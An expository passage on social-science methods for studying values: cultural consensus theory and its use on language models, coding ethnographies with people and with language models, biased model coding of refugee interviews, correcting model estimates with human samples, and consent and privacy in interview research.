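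The fieldworker can now estimate the correct answers. Counting lucky guesses, Anna is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 and Carl 85. If Anna says yes to a question and the two men say no, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the answer is no, assuming yes and no were equally likely beforehand. These estimates are rough, because chance can easily shift a match rate based on 100 questions by five points. A five-point rise in Anna and Ben's match rate, to 79 per cent, would raise her estimated competence from 0.80 to 0.88.

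The theory assumes that all the informants share one culture, with a single correct answer to each question. Suppose instead that Anna, Ben and Carl each have a competence of 0.8, but Carl's community gives the opposite answer to Anna and Ben's on half the questions. He will match Anna and Ben on 82 per cent of the questions where the communities agree and on 18 per cent of the rest, or 50 per cent overall. The formula then gives him a competence of zero, the same as someone who is guessing, even though he is well informed about his own community's answers. With many informants, researchers can check for this by testing whether a second pattern of agreement explains the answers nearly as well as the first.

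The method is also safer for questions about what people in a town expect than for questions about what is right. The daughter may know that her neighbours would criticise her for hiring a carer but think they are wrong. If the fieldworker asks for her own opinion, her disagreement will count as ignorance under the theory.

### Consensus among models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied cultural consensus theory to language models. They used World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries, five with low ethnic diversity ("single-culture") and five with high ("multi-culture"), and divided the questions into 12 subjects. They put the same questions to ten models, using six prompts that told each model which country to answer for. Because survey questions often have more than two answers, they estimated competence from correlations between respondents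 instead of using the formula for yes/no questions.

For each subject, they worked out one consensus from the people's answers and another from the models'. They calculated how often the two matched, and how much more strongly the models agreed with one another than the people did. In the last two columns below, a positive number means a single shared pattern explained more of the models' answers than of the people's.

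| Subject | Matching answers, single-culture | Matching answers, multi-culture | Extra agreement among models, single-culture | Extra agreement among models, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

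On corruption and religion, the models' answers showed mostly the same consensus as the people's but were more uniform. On science and technology, they were similar to one another but mostly differed from the people's. On happiness in the single-culture countries, they showed much less consensus than the people's. Comparing average answers would have missed the excess uniformity on corruption and religion. This matters to developers because a chatbot that can describe a country's usual view of religion may still present it as everybody's view.

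But the models' extra agreement is hard to interpret. Cultural consensus theory assumes that informants answer independently, but five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and two are versions of Llama, so some of the agreement may come from shared training. None of the ten is a leading model today. Treating a country as one culture is also doubtful, especially in the five countries that Pothugunta and Lalor chose for their diversity. They warn that a high competence score means that answers are close to the majority's, not that cultural knowledge is better.

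### Coding the ethnographies of sixty societies

Researchers can also test a general claim by coding old fieldwork. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, proposed that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human life. If so, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. They tested this by coding ethnographies of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of fieldwork. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, they found uniformly positive moral judgements of these behaviours.

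This search for contrary cases is larger than any fieldworker could manage. A single society that condemned people for helping their families would have counted against the theory. The ethnographers had also mostly written their accounts for other purposes, so they are unlikely to have shaped them to fit the theory. The explanations of the ultimatum games lack this advantage, because fieldworkers mostly gave them after seeing the results.

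The coding has weaknesses too. Like a closed question, a scheme with seven categories limits the possible answers, so it can't reveal an eighth moral value. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust and related ideas of purity. The archive is also uneven. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment, criticises research on coded ethnographies in general for missing data, unrepresentative samples of societies and outdated coding schemes. An ethnographer may not mention bravery because the people didn't care about it or because he didn't ask.

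The larger difficulty for a developer is that the result is so general. The widower's daughter already agrees that helping kin is good. She wants to know how much help she owes and whether her brother owes as much. Two societies could both approve of helping kin and dividing burdens fairly, and still give her opposite advice.

In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral Universals*. They built a dictionary of words for each of the seven values and had a program count those words, rather than having people code the texts. They again found most of the values in most societies. But a program that counts words would give the same score to "a man must feed his brother" and "nobody expects a man to feed his brother." The study also used the same archive and theory as the earlier work, so it adds societies but is not an independent source.

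### When language models do the coding

A language model should be able to tell those two sentences about the brother apart. Goodall and colleagues, who include Mullins and Whitehouse from the study of 60 societies, tested seven models on 567 ethnographic texts about rituals in 73 cultures. They compared the models' coding with that of experts using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The best score was 0.41 on the larger set of 115 features and 0.54 on the six features that involved synchrony.

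Models did better on features the texts state openly, such as dancing, than on those a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. They also tended to mark features that weren't there, whereas human coders more often missed features that were. The models agreed with one another less (average kappa 0.23) than the two human coders did.

A single expert coded nearly all of the 115 features, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings that this expert didn't share. On the synchrony features, Goodall and colleagues conclude that the best model matched human reliability for dancing, because its F1 equalled the human coders' kappa of 0.79. But F1 can be much higher than kappa for the same coding decisions. If Coder B in the duty example were a model, its F1 would be 0.73, although its kappa is only 0.39. The models may therefore have been further behind people than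 this comparison suggests. Stronger models have appeared since, and finding out how they perform would require repeating the test.

A coder who makes many mistakes can still be useful if the mistakes are random. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that models made non-random mistakes when coding interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. According to the 2023 version of the paper, trained sociologists coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews, distinguishing concrete ambitions, such as a job as a doctor, from value-laden aspirations, such as a life of dignity. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models apply the same codes.

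The models used most codes too often, some more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's. Many of the errors also varied with who was speaking. In the sociologists' codes, refugees had low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did, and the sex of the eldest child made no clear difference. GPT-3.5's codes showed no clear difference between refugees and hosts, but suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons.

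For example, suppose 20 per cent of parents express low ambitions for their eldest child, whether that child is a boy or a girl. A model finds all of these cases, but it also wrongly applies the code to 15 per cent of the other parents of boys and 5 per cent of the other parents of girls. It will therefore report low ambitions among 32 per cent of parents of boys and 24 per cent of parents of girls. If the two groups are the same size, the model's overall accuracy is 92 per cent, yet the whole eight-point difference comes from its errors.

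As an alternative, Ashwin and colleagues trained small statistical models on the sociologists' codes. These had an average F1 score of 0.54 across all the codes, against 0.41 for GPT-3.5, and their errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one of 19 codes. But the comparison treats the sociologists' judgement as correct, which favours models trained to imitate them, and such models would also reproduce any prejudice the sociologists had. The language models were given machine translations into English, which may have caused some of their errors. Those models are long out of date, though the published version also covers Llama 3. The advice to have people code a sample still applies to newer models, because a researcher can't tell whether a model's errors are biased without good human codes for comparison.

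But she may not need to train a new model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to correct a language model's predictions with human data. The paper is about simulated survey respondents, but the same arithmetic works for coding interviews. Suppose a model codes 2,000 interviews and finds a sense of duty in 30 per cent of them. People then code a random sample of 200 of these interviews and find it in 22 per cent, while the model found it in 32 per cent of the same 200. The model's figure for the sample was ten points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the interviews is 20 per cent. To compare sons with daughters, the researcher has to make the correction separately for each group. The sample has to be random, because interviews chosen for being easy to code would make the model look too accurate.

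A company that uses a model to code its users' conversations, as Anthropic did for *Values in the Wild*, could apply the same check. It should also keep the exact version of the model. Otherwise, a second analyst using the same transcripts and instructions may get different codes without knowing why. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, points out that the outputs of commercial models change unpredictably as developers adjust them, and recommends open-source models with transparent documentation.

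### Consent and privacy

Detailed accounts threaten privacy more than ticked boxes do. Nobody could identify a German respondent from her answer about caring for an ill parent, but someone could identify the daughter from her interview. In a town of 50,000 adults, perhaps 1,000 help to look after a widowed father. If one in 20 of those has an only brother abroad, and one in 25 of that smaller group works at the local school, only two people fit the description. Long questionnaires can also identify people if someone combines enough of the answers, but three sentences from an interview can be enough. Changing the details protects the daughter, but readers need those details to judge whether her case resembles another.

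The practices that make open-ended evidence trustworthy further reduce participants' privacy. An auditor has to read the original notes. If a researcher shows her findings to a family she studied, a brother may recognise what his sister said about him, even if the report omits the sister's name. Guba and Lincoln want reports to be freely available to everyone with a stake in the study, which makes such recognition more likely. They also advise researchers to promise confidentiality only as far as the law allows, because an evaluator doesn't have the legal privilege of a lawyer, a priest or a doctor. A researcher could let auditors read the transcripts in a secure archive and publish only the codes, but then outsiders couldn't check the coding.

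Consent is also harder to obtain. Someone who agrees to a questionnaire can read it first, but the daughter can't know at the start of a two-hour interview that she will end up talking about her marriage. A researcher can show her the transcript afterwards, let her remove passages and ask for her consent again. This second request has to come before a developer trains a model on the transcript, because deleting the file later won't remove what the model learned from it.

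Studies in everyday settings also involve people who never agreed to take part. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a thesis on testing new technology in places such as streets, homes and social media, argues that researchers there often can't uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely changing the research. Someone who walks down a street with experimental lighting becomes a subject without knowing it. The widower and his son are in a similar position when the daughter describes them to an interviewer or a chatbot. A researcher could ask the son for consent, but the widower's memory is failing and he may not be able to give it. The person most likely to decide for him is his daughter, whose account of him the researcher wants to check.
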